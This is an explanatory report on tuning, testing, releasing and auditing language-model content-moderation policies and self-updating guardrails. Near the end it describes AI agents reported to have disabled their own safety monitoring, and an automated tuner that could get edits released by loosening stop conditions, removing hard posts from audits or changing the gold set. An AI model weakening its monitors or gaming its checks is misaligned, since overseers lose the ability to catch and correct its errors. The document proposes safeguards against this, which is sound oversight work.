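The best evidence from a platform comes from ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues built from four sets of 1,000 posts on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts, 84% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, 35% of the unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and none of the posts from verified organisations.

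The models received policy texts of different lengths. The shortest had 242 words of label definitions. Longer versions added the 1,574-word community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the rules, 1,198 words of detail on what each label covers, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60 and Gemma 4 reached 0.52. Bluesky's own system made no false flags but found only about an eighth of the violations, so it scored 0.22. The random set contains only about 25 violating posts, so changing a few decisions would noticeably change any of these scores.

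The policy text steers these models, and much of its effect is to stop them from flagging acceptable content. A model given only a definition of "rude" flags too much. The detailed version adds that crude language is acceptable when it is about a situation rather than a person. Such exceptions are therefore the most important part of a policy for a tuner to preserve, but they are also easy to cut when someone wants a shorter text.

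Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use. The researchers assembled the detailed rules mainly from the documentation of a commercial image classifier that Bluesky relies on, and a language model drafted the wording. Their results show that more detail helps, but they do not show how well a model would apply Bluesky's internal rules.

Some models did not follow the text well. When given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier trained on its own fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Shieldstral, whose developers trained it to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts. Specialised training doesn't always make a model hard to steer, since gpt-oss-safeguard followed PolicyGuard's text well. But an operator can't assume that a model sold for moderation will follow the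 operator's policy.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked the models to quote the passages behind each decision on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 both quoted none of the same 40% of the policy's 177 rules. Some of those rules may have had no matching posts. An operator can check by running a deletion test like the one in *LPG* on posts that an unquoted rule should govern.

Another way to test steering is to ask the model for decisions without any policy, then supply a policy that contradicts them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, did this with two small models. When the policy on medical claims became more permissive, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 69% of its removals. When it became stricter, the model reversed only 10% of its decisions to allow a claim. The researchers conclude that the model strongly resists stricter rules, but the figures probably overstate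 this resistance. In every test, the conflicts under the permissive policy and those under the strict one add up to exactly 100% of the posts. The researchers therefore seem to have counted every removal as a conflict with the permissive policy and every decision to allow a post as a conflict with the strict one, even when the new policy required the same decision. For example, a well-supported medical claim should stay up under the strict policy too. An operator that uses this test should count only the posts that the new policy requires the classifier to relabel.

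### Wording, order and format

An edit can change decisions without changing what the policy means to a human reader. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) rewrote a music service's policy for playlist requests in several styles with nearly the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini then used each version to sort requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. It was most accurate with a version that had sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy version. Presenting the text as plain prose or in data formats such as JSON also changed the results. Adding information such as facts and examples usually helped, though not equally in every category, so the wordy version presumably did worst because of its padding.

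GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but newer tests show the same sensitivity. *LPG* reports that rearranging the rules in a policy cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. In *PolicyGuard*, a JSON version of the policy stopped 92.7% of sensitive prompts and 1.3% of harmless ones, compared with 96.5% and 3.0% for prose. *PolicyGuard* concludes that prose is clearly better, with an overall accuracy of 96.8% against 90.7%. But the JSON version's two rates imply an accuracy of about 96%, unless it also sent many harmless prompts to review. The safer conclusion is that prose caught more sensitive prompts and JSON raised fewer false alarms, so choosing a format is a policy decision.

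Calling an edit "formatting only" is therefore a poor reason to skip its review. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records every change of structure, format or phrasing and the reason for it. They also recognize that documenting every comma is a burden, while documenting too little makes the effects of changes impossible to follow. An operator could save every version automatically, which takes almost no effort, and ask for a written explanation only when an edit changes more decisions than rerunning the old text does.

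### Equal scores and flipped decisions

In the playlist test, a version with altered punctuation had an average accuracy of 0.7890, and a more concise one had 0.7897. A dashboard would show no difference, but each version did better than the other on some categories, and they labelled some of the same requests differently. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity.

The arithmetic is simple when there are only two labels. If two versions have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the posts, they disagree on

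$$D = e_1 + e_2 - 2b$$

Two versions of the classifier that are each 95% accurate can disagree on from 0% of posts, if they make the same mistakes, to 10%, if they share none. On a service with a million daily posts, 10% is 100,000 posts a day.

Even a low rate of disagreement can mean more changed decisions than there are violations. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of decisions on random posts stayed the same as they added policy detail, and they describe the models as largely consistent. But 4% or 5% of 1,000 posts is 40 or 50 changed decisions, about twice the number of posts that broke the rules.

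A table of flipped decisions shows such changes. The operator collects the flips from one fixed set of posts, and people judge them blind, as in a rule review. The table sorts the posts by their correct label and the direction of the change. Suppose the set has 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and both texts are 95% accurate.

| Correct label | Old text | New text | Posts | Most common kind |
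|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | Permitted | Violating | 130 | Insults phrased as comparisons |
| Violating | Violating | Permitted | 50 | Threats phrased as jokes |
| Permitted | Permitted | Violating | 210 | People quoting abuse to report it |
| Permitted | Violating | Permitted | 130 | Friends teasing each other |

The new text corrects 260 decisions and introduces 260 new errors. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, uses only those two totals and would find no difference. F1 rises from 0.76 to 0.78. But the reviewer can see from the third row that the new text silences people who report abuse.

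An operator should test the classifier on both random posts and posts like ModerationBench's lookalikes, a third of which were violations. Random posts show how often an edit changes decisions on the real service, but few of them are borderline. Lookalikes include many more cases in which the wording affects the decision. The operator should report the two sets of results separately, because rates among lookalikes are poor estimates of rates across the service.

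### Pairs that differ in one feature

A table of flips shows which decisions changed but not why. To test a possible cause, the operator can write pairs of posts that differ in one feature. One post might use a slur as an insult, and the other might repeat the same sentence after the words "a man shouted this at me today". If the policy allows people to quote slurs when reporting abuse, the two posts should get different labels. A classifier that flags every slur will get no pair entirely right, which shows that it does not apply the exception. If the posts were scored individually, the same classifier would get half of them right, and the problem may look like a weakness that tuning could fix.

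In other pairs, the label should stay the same, as when Wang and Song changed only the group named in a sentence. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming service Twitch's AutoMod classifier, used a related method. The researchers picked 20 sensitive fragments and had GPT-4o write empowering or educational statements around them to test whether AutoMod followed Twitch's policy on such uses.

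Software can produce pairs easily, but people have to check them. For *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, a reviewer examined 100 edited texts that a language model had already accepted. The edit had removed the intended feature in 98 of them, and the original label was still correct in 94. At that rate, a set of 20 pairs would contain about one bad pair, which could lead a policy team to look for an error that doesn't exist.

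The operator can also keep the post the same and vary the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores image classifiers on whether their decision about the same picture changes when a different policy requires it, and the deletion test in *LPG* does this for text. Both kinds of pair would be worth adding to the cases an operator attaches to a locked clause, especially pairs that fall just inside and just outside the exception.

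### Whether the written reasoning is the cause

A reviewer short of time can be misled by reading a classifier's explanation instead of running tests, because the explanation may not give the actual reason for the decision. If a classifier's explanation is that it removed a post for demeaning a religious group, it might still have removed the post without that feature.

Researchers have become cautious about the reasons models give for their decisions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) catalogues the reasons, such as policy violations or legal risk, that language models gave for refusing to process texts, most of them Wikipedia articles. The researchers did not assume that these were the models' real reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of itself are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

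Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether classifiers that screen AI models' traffic need to reason. Na trained the same small model twice on the same examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When a classifier that reasons regenerated its reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5% for text. Both papers suggest that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision the model has already made.

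Stable verdicts alone are weak evidence that a model's reasoning doesn't affect its verdict. Two competent judges who reason independently about an easy case will also agree nearly every time, and their agreement doesn't show that their reasoning was idle. Na's evidence from inside the model is stronger. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could predict the eventual verdict near the start of the reasoning with almost the same confidence as at the end.

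However, these classifiers judged content by fixed categories of harm, and reasoning may matter more when a model has to apply an unfamiliar policy. In *LPG*'s deletion test, Qwen3-4B did better when it reasoned first, and reasoning also made its verdicts less sensitive to the order of the rules. But even when reasoning helps a model apply a policy, it may not accurately describe how the model reached a particular decision.

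A classifier's reasoning sometimes contradicts its verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe classifiers that identify a harm in their reasoning and then label the item safe, or find nothing wrong and label it unsafe. They check separately whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it. A reviewer can make the same checks by reading. Their classifiers were less accurate on items that scored low on these checks, so looking for contradictions is an easy way to choose which decisions a person should review first. A rationale that passes both checks may still not have influenced the decision.

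Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, offers a more direct test, though not on moderation. Small open models chose among candidate answers to a question and said what was missing from one they rejected, such as a date of death. Rastogi added a sentence that supplied the missing fact and asked again. In one group of models, the odds that the choice changed were about 3.6 times as high with the missing fact as with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Other groups did not clearly repeat this result. The strongest effect came from which candidate received the added sentence, regardless of the stated reason. Even an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate than to one the model hadn't mentioned. In about a third of the specific complaints, the candidate already included the fact the model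 said was missing.

The same test is easy to apply to content moderation. If a classifier's explanation for removing a post is that nothing showed the author was reporting abuse, the operator can add a sentence that shows this and check whether the label changes. The operator should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length, because Rastogi's results suggest that any addition might change the label.

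*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more favourable view of explanations, proposing that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved people's predictions, by an amount that depended on how the researchers built the related inputs, and also made people more confident. Helping people predict the model's behaviour is arguably the right standard for a rule reviewer, who needs to know what the classifier will do with future posts. The rationale "contains a slur" is useful if it leads the reviewer to suspect that the classifier also removes quoted slurs, and to test a few. It is much less useful as the official reason given to the person whose post was removed.

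### Evidence from inside the model

Probes like Na's test for causes in the model's internal activity, which the model's stated reasoning cannot disguise. *ConsisGuard* traced which attention heads, the components that pass information between words, affect the reasoning and which affect the verdict. The relation between these two sets of heads was more distorted in items where the reasoning and verdict matched poorly. Training the classifier to preserve that relation reduced the contradictions.

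This is promising for developers but of limited use to most overseers. It requires access to the model's parameters, which an operator that rents a closed model doesn't have. A probe shows that information about the verdict is present at some point, but not that the model uses it there. The traces in *ConsisGuard* are also averages over many items, so they can't show why a particular post was removed.

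### A policy made of visible cases

The system that earlier sections called Case as Judge is now named CaseLaw. Similar past cases vote on each new post, which makes the final step of each decision visible. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. One model turns a post into a short structured description that keeps the suspicious phrases word for word. Another converts the description into a list of numbers, so that a program can find the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own minimum similarity for voting, and a person decides if no case reaches its minimum.

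The researchers changed a policy by relabelling cases and tested the change on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. The change altered the correct label for 20% of the posts. Average precision across four risk levels fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A conventionally trained model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, as one would expect if it had learned only the old labels. The results come from the company's own test on one subject.

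Because the votes determine the label, a reviewer can list the cases that voted on a removed post, change one and work out exactly which other decisions would flip. The system also retrieved the same five closest cases every time the researchers repeated the process, so these flips are unlikely to be due to random variation. With a written policy, the reviewer would have to rely on the model's explanation or run new tests.

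The reviewer can't see why the system treats two posts as similar, because that depends on the two models. If the description leaves out the words "a man shouted this at me", a report of abuse will look like abuse, and the system will use the wrong cases to decide its label. A policy change also takes work, even though it needs no retraining. If the revised posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels, which would take 67 hours at 30 seconds each. Since the library doesn't state the rule in words, an operator could reasonably keep a written text as the authority and use a smaller library of cases to test whether the classifier follows it.

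### What reviewers can observe

No single kind of evidence covers the wording, the behaviour and its cause.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Whether the wording fits the public rule, contradicts another clause or alters a locked one | How a particular model will apply it |
| Version history | Which text applied to a post, what changed, who approved it and why | Whether the change affected any decisions |
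| Scores, including sealed tests | How often one text and one model are right on posts like those in the test | Which posts changed, and which people bear the errors |
| Flipped decisions | Which posts an edit affects, and in which direction | Why they flipped, and errors that both versions make |
| Pairs that differ in one feature | Whether that feature or clause changes the label | Features that nobody thought to vary |
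| Written reasoning | A prediction to test on similar posts, and a warning when it contradicts the verdict | What actually caused the decision |
| Internal causes | Whether the model had settled on a verdict before it reasoned, and which components affect the verdict | Whether the decision was right, and usually why one particular post came down |

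## Releasing, monitoring and reversing changes

A rule change that passes its tests can still fail on live posts, so the operator has to decide how changes take effect and who can stop them. A person can approve each change before release. Alternatively, the tuner can release changes itself while people audit a sample afterwards, or it can release only changes within limits people have set and send the rest to a person.

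The right choice depends on how easily the operator can undo a mistake, how many posts the change reaches, and how badly a wrong decision hurts someone.

| Change | Can the operator undo a mistake? | Reach | Harm from a mistake | Defensible release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the spam definition, where flagged posts go to a person | Yes, within hours | Dozens of posts a day | A short delay | Automatic, with a later audit |
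| Adding new slang to the clause on insults, where flagged posts are hidden | Mostly, if the operator keeps the posts | Hundreds a day | An interrupted conversation | Automatic within limits |
| Narrowing the exception for quoted abuse | Only in part | Thousands a week | People can't show others the abuse they receive | Approval first |
| Banning a new category of content | Only in part | Hard to predict | Depends on the category | Approval first |

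Waiting for approval can do harm too. If a video that encourages a lethal stunt is spreading among teenagers, a seven-day review like TikTok's would leave it up for a week. For emergencies, an operator could let a rule change take effect at once and expire after 48 hours unless a person approves it.

An operator might release changes automatically only if they flip at most 100 decisions per 100,000 recent posts, flip none of the cases attached to a locked clause, and add no new penalties. The operator should count flips from the last version that a person approved. If it counts from the previous day's version instead, thirty daily edits that each flip 90 different posts can flip 2,700 without anyone's approval.

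### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

The fullest account of automatic release within limits comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Its guardrail screens what people type into customers' AI models and what those models reply. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has been the main way of updating the guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail's classifier is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and SESG changes its training data rather than a written policy. Three software agents do most of SESG's work.

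1. Confirmation: Sangfor's security team learns of failures from customers, its own tests and published research. A program also looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that differ from everything in the training data. The team decides whether it has found a new problem, then writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples.
2. Generation: one agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless.
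3. Validation: another agent checks the examples against the team's description, sends faulty ones back and selects which of the rest to keep.
4. Routing: the last agent trains a new classifier on everything kept so far and tests it. The new version goes live if its F1 is at least 95 on the new problem and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new problem is below 90, the agents generate new data. In all other cases the agent gives the classifier a further round of training. After a second failure, a person takes over.

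People act only to confirm a problem and to take over when the agents fail. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without further help. The exception involved a language with little training data, in which the models that write the examples are weak.

Each SESG update took 16 to 24 hours of elapsed time and about 2 hours of human effort. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours, but that figure is elapsed time and includes training runs, so the saving in labour is smaller than a comparison with the 2 hours suggests. The paper mentions that new threats must "clear release review" but does not describe this review. If people carry it out, they act at three points in the process.

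The release rule requires an F1 of 95, but it permits more wrongful blocking than that score suggests. The test set for one problem, dangerous safety advice, has 128 harmful items and 56 harmless ones. A classifier that caught every harmful item could wrongly block 13 of the harmless ones, or 23%, and still be released. Sangfor's released versions did much better on the two problems for which the paper gives this rate, wrongly blocking 1.5% and 1.7% of harmless items, though these came from other, larger test sets.

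The limit on drops compares each version only with the one before it, so F1 on an old problem could fall by 25 points over five releases without breaking the rule. In practice, F1 on the first problem stayed between 95 and 97 through all six versions. The rule also covers only problems SESG has already handled. On a public moderation benchmark, F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in one release before recovering in the next.

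### Confirming a category is a political judgement

One of the new categories was misinformation about which country a territory belongs to. The paper's example, a claim that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea, is plainly false. But whoever writes the category's description also has to decide how the classifier should treat a statement about a disputed island, and people in different countries would decide differently. The harm categories behind Sangfor's training data follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where the product runs, and include damage to the nation's reputation.

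The security team makes this political judgement when it confirms the category, and the agents then apply it to thousands of examples. The rise in F1 on the territorial category from 21.6 to 99.0 shows that the classifier learned the team's judgement, but it is no evidence that the judgement was right.

Sangfor keeps the confirmation step because it makes it harder for outsiders to feed bad data into the system. The step does not protect against a mistaken or partisan decision by the team itself. Two hours may be enough to confirm that the guardrail misses advice on cheating at cards, but it is very little time to decide what people may say about a border. An operator could send categories like the second to its policy and legal staff and require a written reason before generation starts.

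### The deployed model helps choose its next training data

SESG's validation agent uses the live classifier to decide which new examples to keep. The classifier labels each example eight times. If it makes even one mistake, or its average confidence is 0.8 or lower, the example counts as hard and the agent keeps it. The agent keeps only some of the easy examples, at a higher rate for the label that the classifier already handles better, so that the next version doesn't overcorrect.

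Selecting training examples seems to work. On gambling, a classifier trained on 2,740 selected examples reached an F1 of 98.6, compared with 97.3 when trained on all 4,000. On another problem, the two results were nearly equal.

Keeping the hard examples, where the live classifier disagrees with the recorded label, could also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 examples have wrong labels that the checks missed, and the live classifier labels all 80 correctly. All 80 then count as hard, so the agent keeps them. If it keeps 2,400 examples overall, the share with wrong labels rises from 2% to 3.3%. Before training begins, someone could read 100 of the hard examples, where wrong labels are most likely to collect. This would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

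A badly drawn category may also be hard to notice later. Once its examples are in the training data, the program that searches for unfamiliar groups of conversations no longer flags similar ones as new, so the team would have to learn of the mistake from a customer or an audit.

### Waiting until a rule has enough evidence

A tuner can also hold a new rule back until experience supports it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for guardrails that allow or refuse AI agents' actions. Users report wrong decisions, and a language model turns the reports into general rules in plain words. One such rule allows people in confidential jobs to share public information. The system adds relevant rules to the guardrail model's prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged.

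A rule that has been right once out of one attempt has a perfect record but hardly any evidence behind it. LiSA therefore scores each general rule by a cautious estimate of its accuracy. For a rule with *s* confirmations and *c* contradictions, the score is

$$\text{confidence} = Q_{0.05}\big(\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\;1+c)\big)$$

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy is, given the counts and a starting assumption that every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. *Q* with subscript 0.05 is its 5% quantile, the value that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. With *s* confirmations and no contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1). This gives 0.22 for one confirmation, 0.76 for ten and 0.87 for twenty.

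By default, LiSA uses a rule once its confidence reaches 0.55. This takes five confirmations if there are no contradictions, about seven if there is one, and about fifteen if there are five.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks. Each day, they gave the system the correct answers only for the cases it had got wrong. They then reversed some of those answers to imitate mistaken reports.

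| System | F1, all reports correct | F1, 10% reversed | F1, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with no learned rules | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank, which uses its rules without waiting for evidence | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With 20% of reports reversed, LiSA scored only 0.854 without its confidence check. It scored 0.883 when the check was replaced with the plain share of confirmations, which treats one success out of one the same as twenty out of twenty. When all the reports were correct, removing the check barely changed the average score.

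The count doesn't take into account who is reporting. In the simulation, each report independently had the same chance of being wrong. On a platform, twenty members of a group chat can agree to report posts by people they dislike. A rule against those posts reaches a confidence of 0.87 if each report counts separately, but 0.22 if the operator treats the group as one source. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong. The count also gives trivial and devastating mistakes the same weight, and it can't include people who never report anything.

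LiSA can also start a rule's confirmation count too high. The system groups all the errors reported on one day and writes up to three general rules from them. Each new rule starts with one confirmation for every report in the group that has the label the rule recommends. If six people report wrongful refusals on the same day, a new permissive rule can start with six confirmations and pass the threshold immediately, even if only two of the reports concern its subject. LiSA also writes narrower rules for areas where similar cases have different correct answers, and these rules skip the confidence check.

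An operator that borrows the formula should count separate sources instead of reports, and include only cases that the rule covers and that arose after the rule was written.

### Checking formal rules before use

LiSA's rules are in ordinary language, so two of them can contradict each other without anyone noticing until a case falls under both. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing rules in a formal language with a fixed set of fields and values. For example, a rule might block the sending of data if it is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation.

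A language model proposes changes to these rules, but an ordinary program decides whether to accept them. It rejects any version in which two rules could apply to the same event and give opposite answers. Because the possible values are limited, it can check this for every event the rule language can describe. It also reruns past cases to count the correct decisions a change would break. It weighs these against the errors the change would fix, so it may accept a change that breaks a few correct decisions.

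An accepted rule has no effect until it has enough support. With VEPA's default settings, it needs 13 confirmations if there are no contradictions and about 32 if there is one. Later contradictions can deactivate the rule.

On a mixture of three benchmarks for AI agents, VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA. These scores cover only the events to which VEPA's active rules applied, which favors VEPA because it can decline the cases its rules don't cover. After updates, VEPA got 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, and LiSA got 8.5%. In a separate test on all events, removing the checking program lowered VEPA's F1 by 0.13, and activating rules without waiting for evidence lowered it by 0.03.

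VEPA's 13 confirmations are less strict than they sound beside LiSA's five, because VEPA uses the middle of its estimate where LiSA uses the cautious end. Under VEPA's own assumptions, a rule with 13 confirmations and no contradictions still has a 49% chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 confirmations. Nguyen and colleagues also admit that the confirmations can include the cases from which the language model wrote the rule. They suggest a stricter version that counts only later cases, which would make rules slower to take effect.

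Content moderation poses a further problem because a language model has to fill in the fields before VEPA's rules can apply. For a harassment policy, one field might record whether a slur is quoted or aimed at someone, and deciding that is most of the work of applying the policy. The program can guarantee that the rules do not conflict, but not that the model has interpreted the post correctly. Formal checks are better suited to the parts of a moderation system that already have definite values, such as thresholds, account age, and the penalty for each label.

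### How many decisions to audit

When changes go live before anyone has read their effects, the audit has to be large enough to find mistakes. If a share *p* of flipped decisions is wrong, a random sample of *n* has a 95% chance of including at least one error when

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This takes about 300 decisions at an error rate of 1% and about 3,000 at 0.1%. An auditor who spends 30 seconds on each decision needs two and a half hours for the smaller sample and 25 hours for the larger one.

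These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught only 31% of the mistakes that required them to understand the rules. An auditor with that success rate would need to review about 965 decisions to have the same chance of spotting an error when 1% of decisions are wrong.

Auditors can find an edit's errors with much less reading if they sample only the decisions it flipped. Suppose an edit flips the decisions on 200 of 100,000 posts and gets 20 of those 200 wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors, an auditor needs to read about 29 of the flipped posts, or about 15,000 posts sampled from all 100,000. The operator still needs a smaller sample of all decisions, because some errors are unrelated to the latest edit.

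Finding one error does not establish the error rate, and errors may exist even when a sample contains none. If an auditor checks 300 flips and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. On a service with 100,000 flips a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions. That number may be tolerable if the errors only lower posts in a feed, but it is far too high if they result in permanent bans.

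### Feedback loops after release

Tuners often learn from errors that people report, and missed violations are much easier to report than wrongful removals. Anyone who sees an insult that the classifier missed can complain about it, but when the classifier removes a permitted post, usually only the author can notice, and many authors give up.

Suppose a service misses 100 violations and makes 100 false removals each week. Viewers report 50 of the missed violations, and authors complain about five of the false removals. If the operator adds these cases to the gold set, the set gains ten missed violations for every false removal, and the tuner will tend to broaden the rules. As more posts are removed, viewers have less to report, so complaints fall and the operator may conclude that the policy is improving.

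People can label random samples of removed and permitted posts every week, whether or not anyone complained. Appeals add cases that the random samples would miss, but which cases they add depends on who appeals.

The operator should also keep new cases from influencing decisions until someone has checked them. *Case as Judge* describes a system at Xiaohongshu that uses votes from similar past cases to judge each new post. The system stores newly decided cases in a log outside the active library, and moderators audit a sample of the log against the current policy. Without this separation, a wrong decision could contribute to another on the next similar post, and the two could then outvote a correct case on a third.

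### Releasing a change in stages

Software engineers have two standard ways to try a change on live traffic, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes both for AI models and prompts. In a shadow deployment, the new version labels live items, but the old version still decides what happens to them. In a canary release, the new version decides what happens to a small share of the items. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting a prompt change on 5% to 10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old prompt if the results get worse.

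Shadow deployment can reveal problems that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for AI agents that control physical machines. In each run, tests in an isolated environment found 24 cases of updates drifting from the policy, and shadow deployment found another 17. The proportions will differ for moderation, but live posts also include slang and events missing from a gold set.

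In moderation, shadow deployment also lets the operator compare both texts on the same posts. A comparison between this week's removals and last week's can mislead if an election has started in between. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that canary comparisons use shifting data, and that the shift may also have corrupted the new version meant to respond to it. With shadow deployment, however, the operator pays to classify every post twice and can't see how people react. Users may reword their posts or stop posting once a rule is in force, and only a canary release can show this.

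Before either stage, the operator should write down what will stop the release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends pairing a canary release with automatic triggers that return the system to the old version. Choosing the right measure for a trigger is difficult. For example, the clause that treats every slur as a violation might be released on a service that receives ten million posts a day and normally removes 1% of them. If 10,000 posts a week are from people reporting abuse, a 5% canary release contains about 71 of these a day. The old text would remove 18 of them, and the new text would remove all 71. The 53 extra removals would add only about 1% to the 5,000 posts normally removed from the canary's share each day, so a trigger based on total removals could miss them.

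These 53 additional removals would not trigger an alarm on total removals, because the canary usually removes 5,000 posts a day and that number varies by about 70 through chance alone. An alarm on the removal rate for posts that quote abuse would go off on the first day, because that rate rises from 25% to 100%. The operator therefore needs separate stop conditions for the groups and exceptions it most wants to protect, and people or another classifier must identify the relevant posts.

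A program should be able to stop a release by itself at any hour. Restarting the release should require a person, who can first read some of the posts that triggered the alarm.

### Version records and rollback

An operator who wants to return to an earlier policy needs to know exactly what was running at the time. Restoring the old text may not restore the old decisions if the tuner has also changed a threshold or someone has updated the model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore treats the whole recorded configuration as the thing to roll back. For a moderation system, this includes the enforcement text, stored rules, thresholds, model version, penalties and the program that handles unreadable answers.

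Operators should label each decision with the number of the configuration that produced it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* advises recording the versions of the model, prompt and policy, along with alerts and human approvals. It also warns that these logs can leak private data, so operators have to restrict access to them and remove details they don't need.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes useful safeguards in a system that controls how a company's staff use AI models. The system saves each policy change and the record of it in a single database operation, so neither can exist without the other. Nobody can edit the record afterwards. If a new policy fails to load, servers that are already running keep the last good one. The system also shows administrators which version they have saved and which one is in force. On a moderation service, the two versions can differ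 for minutes or hours, so an investigator who checks only when a rule was saved may attribute a removal to the wrong version.

If a bad clause is live from Monday to Thursday, the operator can roll it back, use the version numbers to find every post it removed, recheck those posts against the old text and restore the permitted ones. This works only if the operator has kept the posts, which may conflict with users' right to have their data deleted. The operator should also practise the procedure, because an untested rollback may fail when it is needed.

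Restoring a post does not bring back the readers it missed while it was down. An announcement of a Tuesday protest is useless if it reappears on Friday. A banned shopkeeper may have lost a week's orders, and some people will have left the service for good. Allowing content that should have been blocked is no easier to reverse. If the bad clause permitted threats, their targets have already read them, and if a guardrail let a password through to an outside AI model, the company has to change the password.

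The effects of a faulty rule can also persist in whatever the operator built from its decisions. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of AI agents that update themselves, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish between blocking a harmful event, repairing its cause and repairing everything later derived from that cause. They found little evidence on how well the last kind of repair works. In moderation, the operator may already have used the labels from a bad clause to train the next classifier, which will keep making the same mistakes after the operator restores the old text.

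Sangfor reduces this problem by training each version from the original base model, so if the team discards a bad version at once, nothing of it remains in the next. If the team notices the bad examples only three versions later, they are in the training data of all three, and classifiers trained on them have helped select later examples. The team would have to remove the bad examples, retrain, and probably repeat those selections.

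When Xiaohongshu's moderators relabel cases after a policy change, they find the affected ones by similarity and keyword search, according to *Case as Judge*. Any case the search misses keeps its label from the old policy, and that label still counts in votes.

### Keeping the tuner away from its own checks

A tuner that can change these safeguards can get its edits released by loosening a stop condition or removing hard posts from the audit, just as one that can change the gold set can raise its score without improving the rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH.

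The operator should run the checks, including the release limits, the stop conditions, the logs and the program that draws the audit sample, under separate accounts to which the tuner has no write access. The sampling program should choose posts after the release, so that nobody can tune the rules to them. If a monitor stops sending data, the release software should stop the release. A real improvement will sometimes require a change to one of the checks. The tuner can suggest the change, but a person who is not responsible for the tuner's score should decide whether to make it.

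Access controls do not help if the check depends on the tuner's work. Suppose a monitor estimates false removals by giving a second model each removed post and the current enforcement text. If the tuner deletes the exception for quoted abuse, the second model receives the same shortened text and also classifies posts that quote abuse as violations. The monitor then reports no increase in false removals, even though nobody has altered the monitor. To catch the deletion, the monitor has to compare decisions with something the tuner can't change, such as labels from people who work from the public rule or the last text that a person approved.

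## Using appeals and outside scrutiny to find errors

People whose posts a service removes have a reason to check its decisions, and the tuner doesn't choose these people. Their appeals to the operator therefore check the rules in a way that a monitor reading the tuner's own text can't.

### Errors that a gold set misses

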